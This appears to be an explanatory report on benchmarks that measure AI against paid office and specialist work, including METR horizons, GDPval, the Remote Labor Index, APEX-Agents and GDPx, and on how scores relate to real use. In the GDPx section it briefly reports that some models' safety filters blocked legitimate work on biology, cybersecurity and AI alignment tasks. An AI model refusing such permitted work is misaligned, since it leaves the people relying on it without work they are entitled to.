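Even a well-measured trend is a weak guide to the distant future. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth curves to the same results. If growth is steadily exponential, AI reaches one-month tasks in September 2028, on average. The date moves up to November 2027 if the curve speeds up, and AI almost never reaches such tasks if it levels off. The post also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, which affects comparisons with jobs that need reliable work.

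### From METR's tasks to paid work

Kwa and colleagues looked for signs that their results might not carry over to ordinary jobs. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But success rose at a similar pace on both, so the trend may hold for messier work, though the tasks agents can finish would be shorter. They did not rule out slower progress on the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job.

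Agents' results also depend heavily on how their work is graded. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but a colleague also cares whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports a similar gap on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

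If an agent loses half its successes, its time horizon shrinks by much more than half. If maintainers rejected half of all passing work at every task length, an agent would reach 50% acceptance only on tasks where it passed the tests every time, which for most agents are very short.

OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges its data show the same weakness METR found on open-ended work that requires judgement.

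Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checks extrapolations of METR's trend against data on work inside OpenAI and Google. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the METR horizons they imply, then compares these with the horizons he finds in the companies' data. At 80% success, the implied horizon is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

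Those ratios compare the same models inside and outside the companies. Naam gets larger ratios, 133 and 177, when he compares the internal figures with the 26.7-hour horizon he derives for the leading models on 1 September. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He concludes that forecasters who extrapolate METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

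The ratios are less certain than they look. The larger number in each is extrapolated rather than measured, and 26.7 hours is well above the point where METR's earlier suite stopped being reliable. The two numbers may also be based on different ways of counting time. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code and the project, then based on METR's figures for contractors and maintainers, the ratio may need to be divided by 5 to 18. That would cut 33 to between about 2 and 7, though the range comes from a small set of tasks.

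Naam also responds to critics who point out that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Such tasks would lower the 80% horizon in particular. If a fifth of the tasks of some length were impossible, an agent would have to finish all the others to reach 80% at that length. Fewer of METR's tasks are impossible, since people have completed most of them.

METR's guidance describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and METR never claimed that horizons on them would match those in a research company. Naam credits METR with understanding this gap and trying to close it. His criticism applies mainly to people who read a one-week horizon as the ability to do a colleague's work for a week.

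## GDPval and other tests built from paid work

METR's tasks come mostly from software, where a program can often mark the result. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product (GDP). It covers a much wider range of office work and uses human experts as judges. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan called GDPval a key way of measuring progress towards AGI, which OpenAI's Charter defines in terms of economically valuable work.

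### How OpenAI chose the tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) selected occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it took up to five of the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its duties, as listed in a US Department of Labor database, as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. They include software developers, lawyers, nurses, concierges and private detectives.

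Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then drew on their own work to write 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and kept the rest private. The task writers estimated that a task takes an expert about seven hours on average, though half take four hours or less, and reviewers checked these estimates.

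GDPval uses GDP to choose its occupations but not to weight them. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so a concierge's work counts as much as a software developer's. The benchmark also leaves out physical work, such as a nurse's hands-on patient care. A GDPval score is therefore not an estimate of the share of GDP that AI could produce.

### From brief to verdict

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), describes a task in which the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The model receives a spreadsheet of prices and a prospective client's request for a quote, but it has to look up certain World Health Organization standards on the web and make sure the quote meets them. It submits the quote as a spreadsheet.

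A grader from the same occupation reads the brief and compares two unlabelled spreadsheets, one from the model and one from a human expert who did the same job. The grader decides whether one is better or they are equally good, and writes down the reasons. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the launch tests, each model attempted every public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 verdicts per model.

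The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders also disagreed fairly often. Agreement between two experts averaged 71%, with half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

The headline figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work as good as or better than the expert's. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest rate at 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. The 10-point gap in wins between the two models shrinks to 3 points when ties are included.

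It also makes 50% look like equality with experts, when equality is somewhat higher. If two equally good professionals compete and 14% of their comparisons end in ties, each wins half of the other 86%, or 43%, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that.

### Scores since the launch

When GDPval launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came second. Claude did best on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, much as METR found for software.

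Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, reached 84.9%, according to SuanNi's *Why GPT‑5.5 Beats Opus 4.7 and Sets a New Global SOTA*. But EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead highlights tests such as OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on that test, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

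Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, rates newer models with GDPval-AA. The test gives every model the 220 public tasks with the same tools and compares the models' work with each other's, as systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* explains. Each model gets an Elo rating, a measure from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 2.1 with a rating of 1866. Human work anchors the scale, but the rating is not a win-or-tie rate, so it can't extend the series that runs from 47.6% to 84.9%. Older ratings also can't be compared directly with newer ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale in September.

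OpenAI wrote GDPval, makes many of the models tested on it and decides which of its own results to publish. A rival's model scored highest at launch, which is evidence against crude bias, and outsiders can rerun the public tasks. But the test conditions differed, because OpenAI ran its own models with web search and a tool for running code, and ran Claude through Anthropic's web app. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it would do better on GDPval, and it did. Developers can evidently raise their scores by training for the test, and the ARC Prize Foundation makes the same complaint about benchmarks of familiar skills.

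### Speed, cost and mistakes

In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company estimated that leading models did the tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. That counts only the model's running time and fees. Someone at work also has to read the result and, if it isn't good enough, do the job again. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time this would take:

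expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

Here w is the model's win rate, used as a proxy for the chance that its work is acceptable. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to complete a public task, and a reviewer needed 109 minutes to review the work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. The expected time with GPT-5 is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the expert would have been slower than working alone.

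Better models save more time, but the time needed to review their work limits the gain. If GPT-5's work had always been acceptable, the expert would still have spent about 113 minutes per task, for a speed-up of about 3.6 times. The calculation understates AI's advantage because it leaves out the time people spend checking each other's work, but it also leaves out the harm from rare disasters, which would reduce that advantage.

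To find out how bad the failures were, the researchers had more experts rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. The experts most often judged the work usable but weaker. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, including about 3% catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

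Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to the experts most often because they had not followed instructions. GPT-5 lost most often because of its formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them removed the squares and, together with some changes to its tools, raised its win rate by about five percentage points. Some of the gap between GPT-5 and the experts therefore came from formatting errors that better instructions could fix.

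### Freelance projects, cluttered folders and specialist work

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the platform Upwork. On average, clients paid about $600 per project and freelancers reported spending 29 hours on it. Experts judge whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. In February 2026, the best score on the index was 4%, by Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.2 Pro had 74% on GDPval.

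Brand and Burnham attribute the gap partly to the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the finished product is usually an office document. The freelance projects require images, sound, video or 3D models, which AI systems handle less well than text. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, all made from photographs. Such projects take a long time mainly because they involve many fiddly details.

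The tools also held the models back. In one setup, the models worked on a Linux computer that couldn't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use weaker substitutes. Another setup steered them towards particular video and image generators, and the flaws of those generators showed up in their work. Early tests also had a one-hour limit. The organisers later extended the time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored 4%, so the time limit alone can't explain the low scores.

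APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its maker, Mercor, hires professionals to write training and test material for AI developers. The tasks take experts only about two hours, but an AI agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished projects and papers about other clients. An AI model then checks the answer against a list of required facts.

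The top score was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5% (±4.7 points). Part of the rise may come from a change in the benchmark, since the current leaderboard uses version 1.1. Familiarity may also account for some of it, since all 480 original tasks were public. Mercor's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, give some idea of how much familiarity could matter. Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the published questions but 73.0% on Mercor's extended version, though the new questions may be harder.

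SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, launched GDPx in November 2026 as a successor to GDPval. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's first trillion dollars of revenue will come from a few sectors where the best models pay off most. They also consider GDPval's tasks outdated, since OpenAI designed them before agents were widely used. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

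Claude Opus 5.5 leads SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard with 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Some models lost points because their safety filters blocked work on biology, cybersecurity or AI alignment, so their scores partly measure what their companies allow them to do.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% (February 2026); 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
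| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | 29 hours | 4% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Experts in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% (February 2026); 75.5% (version 1.1) |
| GDPx | Specialist companies in 11 fields | – | 12% (November 2026) |

In February, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supported opposite conclusions about whether AI could do most digital work. Even within one profession, the answer depends on who picks the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, while nearly every model scores zero on the finance and legal tasks in GDPx. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models would rarely solve, so the low scores on GDPx largely reflect that selection, as do low scores on a new version of ARC-AGI.

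The benchmarks agree better on which models are strongest. Opus 5.5 is first on GDPx and GDPval-AA, and it is second on APEX-Agents by less than the margin of error. Work tests therefore seem more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how much of the world's work a model can do. That estimate requires deciding which work to count and in what proportions. SemiAnalysis bases that decision on expected AI revenue, which is reasonable for investors but odd for a benchmark of general capability.

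### From tasks to jobs

Brand and Burnham expect AI models to become more useful in practice as they improve on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. But they don't think high scores would mean AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. The model gets one brief and hands in one set of files. No client changes their mind or asks for another draft, and no company policy or strategy affects what counts as a good answer. They predict that professionals will do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

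In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's self-contained briefs to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Later models may cope better, but a test with full briefs would not show whether they do.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares GDPval scores with model use among customers on two ChatGPT plans for organisations. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Across 19 kinds of department, the advanced models' share of use tended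 to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the relevant GDPval tasks, with a correlation of 0.34.

This fits the first half of Epoch AI's judgement, but only weakly. A correlation of 0.34 means that benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments (0.34 squared). With only 19 departments, chance could also produce a correlation this large. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, which includes zero. OpenAI's researchers also caution that benchmarks miss some of what drives usage.

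Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that better GDPval performance caused the growth, because departments may also differ in their budgets, their managers' enthusiasm or how easily they can use AI with confidential data. Requests measure demand rather than finished work. A department might send more of them because the model does the job well, or because each job takes several attempts. The study also can't test the second half of the judgement, since a department could triple its use of AI without handing over a complete job.

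Another comparison suggests that the link between test scores and use can change quickly. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point rise in a measure of model intelligence is now associated with 20% more traffic from developers, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. This may be because many models are now good enough for common jobs, so price and convenience matter more.

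The predicted shift to delegation has better support. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for giving work to agents. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI. The task lengths are estimates for the work users requested, whether or not the agents finished it.
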